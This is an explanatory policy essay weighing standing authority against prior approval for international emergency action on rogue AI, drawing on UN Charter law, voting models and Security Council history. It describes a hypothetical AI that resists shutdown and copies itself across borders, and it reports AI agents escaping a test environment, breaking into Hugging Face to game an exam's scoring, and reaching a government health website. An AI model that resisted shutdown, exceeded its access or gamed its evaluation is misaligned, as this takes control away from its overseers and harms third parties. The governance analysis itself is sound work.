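# Standing Authority or Prior Approval for Urgent International Action on AI

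## The choice between standing authority and prior approval

A dangerous AI system running in one country can spread to computers in others within hours, while the governments that want to stop it may need days or weeks to agree on a response. International rules deal with such emergencies in two basic ways. Under a *standing authority*, states agree in advance that a named government, company or official may act once stated conditions are met, without a new decision. Under *prior approval*, a named body must agree to each intervention before it begins. States have debated the two designs for wars, epidemics, oil shortages and arms inspections. For AI, the debate is new and most of the necessary institutions and procedures do not exist, but *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists emergency intervention and joint response among the mechanisms the world should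 put in place.

Suppose an AI system in a data centre in country A ignores an order to shut down. It has copied itself to rented servers in countries B and C, and one of the copies is breaking into hospital networks in country D. The developer can close the system's accounts if it still controls them, and the cloud company can disconnect the servers. A's government can order the data centre there to switch off, but it has no power over the machines in B and C. D's government has no power over any of the machines. Rules for urgent action have to settle who may act in such a case and who must agree first.

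Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that an incident may occur in a single state, but dealing with a system that has entrenched itself worldwide will require either coordinating with other nations or violating their sovereignty. Gruetzemacher also describes a short window in which a system has broken free but still depends on computers that people can identify. That window is the main argument for speed. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, points out that a small number of firms in a small number of jurisdictions control computing power, cloud services and model development, while states keep the powers of coercion. The ability to shut a system down may therefore lie with a firm, and the legal authority to do so across borders with a government.

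### Mixed forms

An *urgent intervention* is any measure, from suspending a service to using force, taken to stop or contain a threat before the normal decision process could finish. Few real rules leave such measures entirely unrestricted or require a vote before every one, and most combine elements of standing authority and prior approval.

A standing authority needs a *trigger*, the stated condition that brings it into force. Some triggers are based on measurements. US stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall fast enough, and a nuclear reactor shuts down when its readings leave the safe range; Gruetzemacher offers both as models for AI. But no gauge measures loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public sources, describes loss of control as a matter of degree, from deviations that people can easily contain, to severe damage that is hard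 to contain, to permanent harm. A treaty would have to pick a point on that scale, and somebody would have to judge whether a given incident had reached it.

Voting rules differ in what happens in a *deadlock*, when a body fails to decide because its members disagree or one of them holds a veto. Under a *vote to start*, a measure goes ahead only if a set majority votes for it, while under a *vote to stop*, it goes ahead unless a set majority votes against it. Suppose a body of fifteen members needs nine votes for any decision, and seven members favour disconnecting a system while eight oppose it. The system keeps running under a vote to start, because fewer than nine members voted for disconnection, but is disconnected under a vote to stop, because fewer than nine voted against it.

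Other devices apply once a measure is under way. A *sunset clause* ends it on a set date unless someone renews it. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, argues that emergency measures tend to outlast the need for them, so a state does better to design short-term powers deliberately than to improvise them in a panic. He would require a larger legislative majority at each renewal. Ackerman was writing about terrorism and domestic law, but the same concern applies to international action on AI. A *review after the fact* examines whether there was good reason for an action once it has begun or ended. *Retroactive endorsement* is the competent body's approval of something a state has already done without that body's consent.

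Reviews of this kind can ask whether an act was *legal*, meaning the law permitted it, or *legitimate*, meaning those affected have good reason to accept it. An act can be one without being the other. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies coordinate AI regulation. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replied that such a group would struggle with legitimacy, because states outside it would have had no part in shaping rules they were supposed to obey, and with verification, because it could not observe some of the places where risks arise. Ryan wants a broader body to hold the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. A coalition could give itself clear standing authority that binds its members and still face both objections.

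One proposal combined several of these parts. In the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), the Secretary-General asked the General Assembly for a "standing authority" to convene an Emergency Platform, a set of protocols for bringing together governments, international lenders, companies and experts in a worldwide crisis. The list of possible crises included large-scale disruption in cyberspace. The Secretary-General would weigh the severity, reach and complexity of the shock, consult the relevant authorities, convene the platform for a finite period and report regularly to the Assembly. The Secretary-General could use the platform to press participants for commitments, but not to order them to act. The time limit was weak because the Secretary-General could also extend the platform.

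International bodies do not always wait for such a mandate. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, describes how the UN Security Council, the World Health Organization and the European Union stretched the limits of their competence in large crises. In E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen distinguishes a ratchet, in which the exceptional power becomes permanent, from a rollback, in which opponents win limits on it, as they did after years of struggle over the Security Council's blacklists of terror suspects. Unlike improvisation, a written standing authority sets limits beforehand, but a body that stretched its powers in one crisis may well stretch a written trigger in the next.

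### A ladder of measures

How much consent an intervention should need depends on how much damage it does and how easily someone can undo it. For countries A to D, the options are roughly as follows.

| Measure | Example | Who has the means | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | D tells B and C that copies are running on their servers | Any government or company | A correction, though some embarrassment remains |
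| Suspending a service | The developer turns off access to the model | The developer, sometimes on a regulator's order | Usually within hours |
| Cutting off computing power | Operators disconnect the servers in B and C | Cloud companies, data centres, the host states | Possible, but other customers lose service meanwhile |
| Seizure | Police in B take the chips | The host state; any other state would have to enter B | Slow |
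| Force | D destroys the data centre in B | Armed forces | None |

Gruetzemacher sorts measures for containing an AI system into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures shut down computing clusters or cloud regions and cut network links. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power, to prevent an outcome even worse than the catastrophic side effects this would have for billions of people. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers that people can reset quickly for accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for anyone to follow, and deliberate escalation, with approval at a higher level for each step, against a system that is actively resisting. Automatic devices are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would itself cause a catastrophe.

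That amounts to standing authority for milder measures and prior approval for more drastic ones, which seems sensible. But Gruetzemacher allows that protocols might have to default to the most drastic measures without further orders if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. That would be standing authority where a mistake would do the most harm.

Permission to act is also useless without the means to act. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists what an emergency shutdown would require, beginning with finding the hardware on which a rogue system is running. The paper calls it an optimistic scenario if the system has reached just a few data centres that are easy to locate.

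A general law already governs the top rung, the use of force. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Under Article 42, the Security Council may take military action to maintain or restore international peace and security if it considers that milder measures would be or have proved inadequate. Under Article 51, states may defend themselves, alone or together, if an armed attack occurs, until the Council has taken the necessary measures. They must immediately report what they do to the Council.

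The Charter therefore contains both designs. Article 42 requires prior approval, while Article 51 works as a standing authority with a trigger, a duty to report and an end point. To use Article 51, Country D would have to argue that a break-in by a system nobody controls is an "armed attack", and the text offers little support for that. Short of force, Article 41 lets the Council call on members to interrupt communications, and its telegraph-era wording is broad enough to cover network links. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, would permit much more, up to military strikes.

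### What waiting costs

A rough calculation shows when it pays to wait for approval. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, and L the harm if nobody acts. Let d be the share of L that people suffer while the approving body deliberates, and b the chance that it blocks action in a real case. In a *false alarm* the suspected threat is not real and intervention does needless harm; call that harm C, and let f be the share of false alarms that the approval process catches. Assume that action, when it comes, averts all the remaining harm. The expected cost per alarm is then:

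Standing authority: (1 − p)C

Prior approval: pL[b + (1 − b)d] + (1 − p)(1 − f)C

Under standing authority, someone acts immediately on every alarm, so real threats do no damage and the only losses come from acting on false alarms. Under prior approval, a real threat does its full damage if the approving body blocks action, and a share d of that damage if the body agrees late. The body also approves action on some false alarms.

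Suppose one alarm in five is real (p = 0.2), ignoring a real alarm does 100 units of harm (L), and acting on a false one does 20 (C). Suppose also that the body blocks action in 30% of real cases (b = 0.3) and catches 80% of false alarms (f = 0.8). The expected harm per alarm under standing authority is 0.8 × 20 = 16. Under prior approval, it is 7.4 + 3.2 = 10.6 if a tenth of the harm occurs during the wait (d = 0.1), but 14.4 + 3.2 = 17.6 if six-tenths does (d = 0.6). Prior approval is therefore the better rule only when d is below about 0.49. Never acting would result in an expected harm of 20, so neither rule looks very good on these numbers.

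The numbers are invented, but changing them shows what the choice depends on. Deadlock can do as much damage as delay. Even with d at only 0.1, the expected loss under prior approval rises to 16, the same as under standing authority, if the body blocks 60% of real cases. A harsher measure favours prior approval. If C rises to 60 and d is 0.6, the expected loss is 48 under standing authority and 24 under prior approval, though both are worse than doing nothing. The body would need better evidence to make such a measure worthwhile. If it caught 95% of false alarms, the expected loss under prior approval would fall to 16.8. This fits Gruetzemacher's demand for extremely high confidence before anyone takes Class 2 measures.

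Raising L has the largest effect. At L = 1,000, the expected loss under prior approval is at least 63 even if the body decides instantly, because it sometimes blocks action, while the expected loss under standing authority is still 16. Anyone who believes that a system could end civilisation will find prior approval hard to accept. But C would also be higher than 20 for bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state, and such a large estimate of L rests on very little evidence.

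When a measure is reversible, acting at once and voting later on whether to stop can have a lower cost than either standing authority or prior approval. If the developer suspends the system immediately and a body lifts the suspension on finding a false alarm, after a quarter of C has occurred, the cost falls to 6.4 with the original numbers. If the body also wrongly lifted a tenth of justified suspensions, that would add at most 2. With an air strike, the whole of C occurs immediately, so the later vote saves nothing and the cost returns to 16.

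The formulas leave out two things that matter in practice. A careful government screens its own alarms before acting, which raises p. The formulas also add up harm across everyone, but in the example the hospitals are in D and the innocent cloud customers are in B, so B's government has no particular reason to minimise the total.

Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, addresses that conflict of interests in the case of geoengineering. Putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere is so cheap that one country could cool the whole planet. Weitzman compares the loss to each state that did not want the action, w, with the loss to each state that wanted it and did not get it, scaling the two so that they add up to one. If a share s of states would gain, acting is worthwhile when s(1 − w) exceeds (1 − s)w, which reduces to s being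 greater than w. Where wrongful action is three times as bad as wrongful inaction, w is 0.75 and the right rule is a three-quarters majority. In Weitzman's full model, states choose how much to cool, and a supermajority vote is again optimal, under assumptions that Weitzman calls very strong.

### The unilateralist's curse

The calculation so far has assumed that one party decides whether to act. In the example, the developer, the cloud company and several governments may each be able to act alone, and the chance of a mistake grows with their number. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Each actor in their model wants only the common good and estimates the value of an action with some random error. A harmful action therefore goes ahead if even one actor overestimates its value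 by enough. Their examples include Thomas Austin, who released wild rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many other people could have done the same.

If each of N independent actors has a chance q of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With ten actors who each mistake a false alarm for a real one 5% of the time, at least one acts in about 40% of false alarms. Requiring two of them to agree reduces that to about 9%.

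The curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block an action that should happen. Bostrom and colleagues cite the Security Council veto as an example. Requiring unanimity prevents almost all action on false alarms, but it also prevents most action on real threats. If each of ten members recognises a real threat 80% of the time, all ten agree in only 11% of real cases, so b in the cost formula is 0.89.

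Requiring six of the ten to agree gives far better results than either extreme. They then act in 97% of real cases and in fewer than three false alarms in a million. This is why Bostrom and colleagues favour majority votes among those able to act. When there is no time to vote, they suggest that an actor go ahead only if it judges that a majority would vote yes. That advice would suit an emergency measured in hours, provided governments can guess each other's views honestly. The paper leaves open who should have a vote. Everyone affected may have a better claim than the few able to act, and a state that intends to act whatever the result perhaps should not have a vote.

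The curse may not be a general argument against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history seems full of mavericks who were right, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. But they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse is not inherent to all agents, since those who know they are fallible act more cautiously. The original paper has a supporting calculation, in which the estimated benefit an actor should require before acting nearly doubles as the group grows from two to four. A government under attack may not reason this way.

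All these percentages assume that the actors err independently, and in an AI emergency they may not. The developer holds the logs, and ten governments may be reading the same briefing. If the briefing reports a false alarm as a real threat 5% of the time and every government believes it, all ten will be wrong in 5% of false alarms, whether the rule requires one state or ten. If it identifies real threats 80% of the time, all ten will agree in 80% of real cases instead of 11%. Shared intelligence therefore weakens the curse and eases deadlock, but a vote based on it no longer catches errors in the evidence. In the cost formula, f drops to zero, so any delay makes prior approval worse than standing authority. To catch such errors, the approving body would need its own evidence, for instance from inspectors with direct access to the servers.

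## The AI incidents of 2026 and the agreements that followed

For much of July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had the logs of a security breach by its own AI agents but did not know what was in them. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. During testing, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. That breach and an earlier one in Australia prompted much of the autumn's diplomacy on AI emergencies.

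### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was testing AI agents on a hard cybersecurity exam when they escaped the test environment and reached the internet. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, summarised OpenAI's investigation and a separate analysis that OpenAI requested from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood concluded that its main aim was to learn how the exam's automated scoring worked in order to trick it.

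| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 or 9 July | The attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its height and ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by an AI agent, and that it has told law enforcement; it does not know whose agent it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affects OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
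| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI dates the start of the attack to 8 July, while Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's account, dates it to 9 July. Counting from 8 July, OpenAI took 12 days to discover that its agents had attacked someone, and the attack had ended a week earlier. The cost formulas in the previous section assumed that an alarm sounds as soon as a threat appears. Here most of the delay came before the alarm, when a standing authority would have been no faster than prior approval. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

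Hugging Face needed no permission to defend its own servers, but it needed tools to do so. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, its security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The team instead ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to models with looser filters only after the incident. An agreement to lift the filters for any verified company under attack would have been a very modest but useful standing authority.

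No international body ordered any of this or had the power to. Hugging Face contained the attack, OpenAI changed its own controls, and OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, published its assessment on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack ended. The panel defines loss of control as a situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The panel warned that the end of this attack did not guarantee that people can reliably control such agents. A treaty could use the panel's definition as a trigger, but states would probably argue about the word "reliably".

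### Australia, June to September 2026

The Australian breach crossed a border and affected a government website. In June an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files on the site, which had data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Indian Express reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach to reporters in New York on 23 September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government had learned of it only that month. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

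Australia was in much the same position as country D in the earlier example. It could secure its own website, but it had no obvious power over the company's servers abroad, and for about three months it did not know there was anything to respond to. Such a delay calls for better monitoring if the developer fails to notice what its agents are doing, and for a law or treaty that requires it to report if it notices and keeps quiet.

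### What each agreement authorises

An agreement on emergencies may create a duty to notify others of an incident, a power to convene the parties, or a power to intervene by shutting down a dangerous system or ordering its operator to do so. Only the power to intervene can stop the system. The four initiatives that followed the breaches dealt mostly with notification.

| Initiative | Notify | Convene | Intervene |
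|---|---|---|---|
| Stubb-Støre call, 21 September | Signatories ask governments to share reports of serious incidents | Signatories ask UN members to explore an institution that could do this | Nothing |
| Security Council meeting, 23 September | Speakers ask for common definitions and a reporting system | The Council uses its existing power to meet | No new power |
| US-China channel, 25 September | Each government can alert the other | The two sides agree to hold further talks | Nothing |
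| Paris Call, 9 November | Signatories promise better alerts and notification | Signatories will study a mechanism for cooperation | Developers promise to have means of interrupting their own models |

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) within days of appeals by several AI company leaders to slow development. It has signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Albanese signed it two days before disclosing the Medicare breach. The United States and China did not join (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

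The signatories asked companies for mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. They asked UN members only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. As proposed, the institution would have no power to switch off an AI system.

Its trigger would also be a model's abilities rather than an incident. A developer could therefore cross a capability threshold in the laboratory without harming anyone, and an agent with unremarkable abilities could break into a hospital without setting off the trigger. A capability trigger has the advantage of coming early, perhaps before any emergency. But the signatories did not settle who would set the thresholds or decide whether a model had crossed one.

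Two days later, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on advanced AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise, which would bring AI within the Council's remit. The briefing gave the Council no new powers, but if the other members agreed with France, the Council could use its existing Charter powers, such as calling on states to interrupt communications.

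The experts and executives who spoke asked for much less than that. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists their requests. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for rapid reporting and secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of their agents' actions. Delangue's proposal is the most demanding and would have helped most in July, when the victim had evidence of an attack and the developer had evidence of who was behind it.

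US President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He said that nobody can govern technology they do not understand, and that bodies like the Council should share best practices so that states can build capacity at home. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for continuous improvement of regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for giving development and security equal importance.

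"Emergency response" could mean an international body with its own powers, or each state preparing for trouble and telling its neighbours. The US objection rules out only the first. On 25 September, two days after the meeting, the White House announced a direct channel with China.

### The US-China channel

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". The two governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described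 the channel on 10 November as a way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents.

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

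Triolo also observed that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. In July the US government could not have warned China that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because OpenAI did not know.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent reported an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This would rule out a machine that bombs a data centre automatically when it detects a rogue AI, but not a president's standing authority to order the strike. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according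 to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and Bessent did not mention the incident channel in his reported remarks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that, back in Washington, Trump said the two countries could work on safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins".

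### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November involved companies directly. The meeting had about fifty participants, including several heads of government, the US Treasury secretary and executives from seven AI companies, according to ABC Color's report on the French presidency's communiqué. The signatories promised stronger early warning and notification of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. They also agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

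Developers of advanced models promised to set up ways to interrupt them, which was the closest any commitment that autumn came to intervention. But developers would still decide for themselves when to interrupt a model, and ABC Color's account mentions no right for a government or international body to order a shutdown.

In the earlier example, suppose A is the United States and B is China. A could warn B about the copies on B's servers if the channel was working and A considered the incident serious enough. If the developer had signed the Paris Call, it should be able to interrupt the original system, though perhaps not the copies on rented machines in B and C. D's hospitals would still depend on someone choosing to warn them, unless the signatories had built their notification system by then.

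### Preparing rules before a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) had explained in March why states would find it hard to go further. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, they argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A severe crisis might weaken these objections for a while, so Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare draft treaties, agreed red lines and emergency mandates in advance.

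The evidence comes from three earlier crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, every major economy suffered at once and officials understood how the damage spread. Central banks and finance ministries already existed and used emergency powers to get around the usual vetoes. One later reform works as a standing trigger. When a bank's score for global importance passes a threshold, the bank automatically faces closer supervision and extra capital requirements. Poorer countries had little influence on the new rules.

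WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. A researcher working independently stopped its spread by buying an internet domain name. Britain strengthened its arrangements for cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures. The case also shows the value of letting people take cheap, harmless measures without asking permission.

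Governments largely acted on their own during COVID-19, although its scale and urgency should have led them to cooperate. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not enforce a common response, and governments argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines.

The three cases are good evidence that having institutions in place beforehand helps. They are weaker evidence for international emergency powers, because the bodies that acted fastest in 2008 were mostly national. The paper's proposal for automatic powers is also national. It would let a government demand data, temporarily restrict an AI system's operation and open international channels, under conditions set in advance and subject to judicial limits. Such a law would have let the US government act against OpenAI's agents once it knew about them, but would have given Australia no power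 over them.

At the international level, the paper recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties. The model is a US-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, which was ready years before states adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. States would still have to agree to a prepared treaty after the crisis began, so this is prior approval with the drafting done early. In the cost formula, early drafting lowers d, the share of the harm that occurs during deliberation, but does not change b, the chance that someone blocks action. It would probably help more with the rules that follow an emergency than with the first 48 hours. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that using such drafts would depend on political will at the time. They also suggest that international organisations prepare protocols they can activate within their existing mandates without waiting for states to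 agree, which is closer to a standing authority.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before the incidents, Leicht doubts that the great powers will accept any substantial scheme in advance. Leicht gives much the same reasons as Chatham House, but adds that governments' views of AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate, so a bargain struck when ministers were worried about deepfakes will not last once they discover that AI matters for national security. Leicht expects narrow deals at late-night crisis summits instead, and recommends having short, modular proposals ready for them.

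Both sides support drafting early but disagree about how much states can settle beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to align on key obligations and, in general terms, on enforcement, while Leicht thinks any such agreement would break down as priorities shifted.

The events of autumn 2026 fit Leicht's forecast fairly well. Within one week, the United States rejected global governance and accepted a narrow channel with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations allow. But Wilkinson and colleagues would not have expected much more from these incidents. They look for undeniable harm to all the major powers alike, while the July breach involved two American companies and the Australian breach did little direct damage. A disaster that hurt the United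 States and China equally might change what both would accept.

A former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, argued in IPS Journal that governments can move quickly when they want to, and that the institution proposed in the Stubb-Støre call should have an emergency mechanism. The same article describes how the 2021 deal on a global minimum corporate tax unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States from it. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, Leicht's example of a narrow deal that worked, did not last either. A great power could likewise accept an emergency scheme after one AI crisis and leave it before the next.

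## The UN Security Council: approval case by case

The Security Council has the powers that the AI institutions proposed in 2026 would lack. It can order all 193 UN members to cut a country's communications, or authorise some of them to attack it. But its fifteen members must vote on each case separately, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a decision. The Council has tried prior approval in more emergencies than any other body.

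### How the Council decides

Under Article 39, in Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Its members have read these terms broadly. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* lists civil wars, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the threats the Council has recognised. The Council could probably add a runaway AI system, but it would not have to.

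Article 40 lets members call for provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, while they are still deliberating and without prejudging who is in the right. A call to suspend an AI service while experts examine the logs would fit this article quite well. Article 41 covers sanctions and other measures short of force, and Article 42 covers the use of force.

Under Article 27, procedural decisions need nine votes from any members. All other decisions need nine votes including those of the permanent members, though in practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision. Any of the five permanent members can therefore veto action before it starts. States that are parties to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. Chesterman (2025), in *Untied Nations?*, explains that the founders thought it unrealistic to extend this duty to abstain to enforcement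 decisions. A permanent member can therefore also veto enforcement action against itself.

The founders also meant the Council to have troops. Article 43 provided for agreements in which states would promise forces, facilities and rights of passage in advance, and Article 45 called for air units ready for immediate use. States never concluded one of these agreements, so the United Nations has to negotiate for troops every time it sets up an operation, and no state has to send any.

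The Council has no forces of its own, so it authorises willing states to use theirs. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council condemned the invasion within hours. It did not authorise a coalition to use "all necessary means" until 29 November, when the troops were still gathering. Chesterman observes that authorisations in the following decade depended on a state or group of states already willing to lead. An intervention therefore needs both the Council's approval and a government willing and able to carry it out.

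### Rwanda and Libya

| | Rwanda, 1994 | Libya, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis begins | 6 April | Mid-February |
| Council's first major decision | 21 April: cuts the UN force already there | 26 February: refers Libya to the International Criminal Court |
| Council approves a military operation | 17 May: a larger UN force; 22 June: a French-led operation | 17 March: Resolution 1973 |
| Forces act | French-led troops in late June; a tenth of the larger UN force by 25 July | 19 March: air strikes |

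The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda when the genocide of the Tutsi minority began. An independent inquiry found in its 1999 report (reproduced on ReliefWeb) that their commander, Roméo Dallaire, had warned UN headquarters three months earlier that an informant had described a plan to exterminate Tutsi. Dallaire wanted to raid an arms cache, but headquarters decided that a raid would exceed the mission's mandate. It did not inform the Council, which could have widened the mandate.

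After the murder of ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops and campaigned for the whole mission to leave. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 912 (1994)*, passed unanimously on 21 April, left a minimal force to mediate, monitor events and help relief work where it could. Eight days later the Secretary-General asked the Council to reconsider. Members spent almost three weeks arguing over whether a larger force should have enforcement powers, while the United States and Britain asked for more detail on how it would operate.

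Rwanda held one of the Council's elected seats that year. At the Council's *3377th Meeting* (1994), on 17 May, Rwanda's foreign minister blamed the massacres on the rebels fighting the government and argued against an arms embargo on Rwanda. Evidence gathered by the UN's human rights chief suggested that government forces had planned some of the killing.

No permanent member cast a veto over Rwanda. Vetoes over mass atrocities were rare in the 1990s, according to *The Responsibility Not to Veto* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2018). The inquiry blamed a lack of resources and will, and its chairman, Ingvar Carlsson, told the Council that it had had the power to prevent at least some of the tragedy (United Nations, 2000). On 25 July, more than two months after approval and a week after the rebels had taken control of most of the country, the larger UN force had 550 of its 5,500 troops. The killing was over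 before most of the troops arrived. The formula in the first section leaves out this delay because it assumes that approval leads straight to action.

A standing authority would have let Dallaire act in the first hours, and he arguably had one. In November 1993 he had sent headquarters draft rules on the use of force, including a paragraph on crimes against humanity. Headquarters never replied, and the inquiry thought it reasonable of him to treat the rules as approved. The mission did not apply that paragraph when the killing began. The inquiry believed that 2,500 troops should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres. But they had five road-worthy armoured personnel carriers, and one contingent had stopped obeying orders, so permission alone might not have achieved much.

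The Council moved quickly once a government offered soldiers. France formally proposed an operation on 20 June, and the Council approved it two days later. *Security Council resolution 929 (1994)* passed by ten votes to none, with five abstentions, and limited the operation to two months. When the Council voted, the genocide in Rwanda had been going on for eleven weeks. The Secretary-General had estimated at the end of May that between 250,000 and 500,000 people were dead.

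In Libya, the governments willing to intervene were ready before the vote. Resolution 1973, which authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces, passed by ten votes to none with five abstentions. French, British and American forces began their strikes two days later, about a month after the uprising started. A month is fast for the Council, but in an AI incident the time for useful action may last only hours.

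### Who interprets the mandate

The states that carry out a Council decision also interpret it. In July 1994 France wrote to the Council that it intended to create a protected zone in south-western Rwanda. France believed the existing mandate covered this but wanted the UN's support. Several delegations raised questions, and the Council never formally replied. Two weeks later the Council issued a statement reaffirming the zone's humanitarian nature, which amounted to a mild retroactive endorsement.

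The disagreement over Libya was far more serious. Resolution 1973 allowed force to protect civilians and ruled out a foreign occupation. The coalition kept bombing until the rebels had overthrown Gaddafi. Chesterman writes that some governments welcomed the fall of a murderous dictator, while others complained of regime change disguised as humanitarian action. The coalition could argue that civilians would not be safe while Gaddafi ruled, and the resolution's phrase "all necessary measures" did little to settle whether it allowed the coalition to help overthrow him.

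In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence against protesters, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya as a reason for caution. Russia vetoed 18 drafts on Syria between then and July 2023. Policy Options attributes the Council's failure to respond collectively to the killing in Syria to the veto. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Libya. Syria was a Russian ally with a Russian naval base, and several of the vetoed drafts dealt with aid deliveries or chemical weapons investigations and would not have authorised force.

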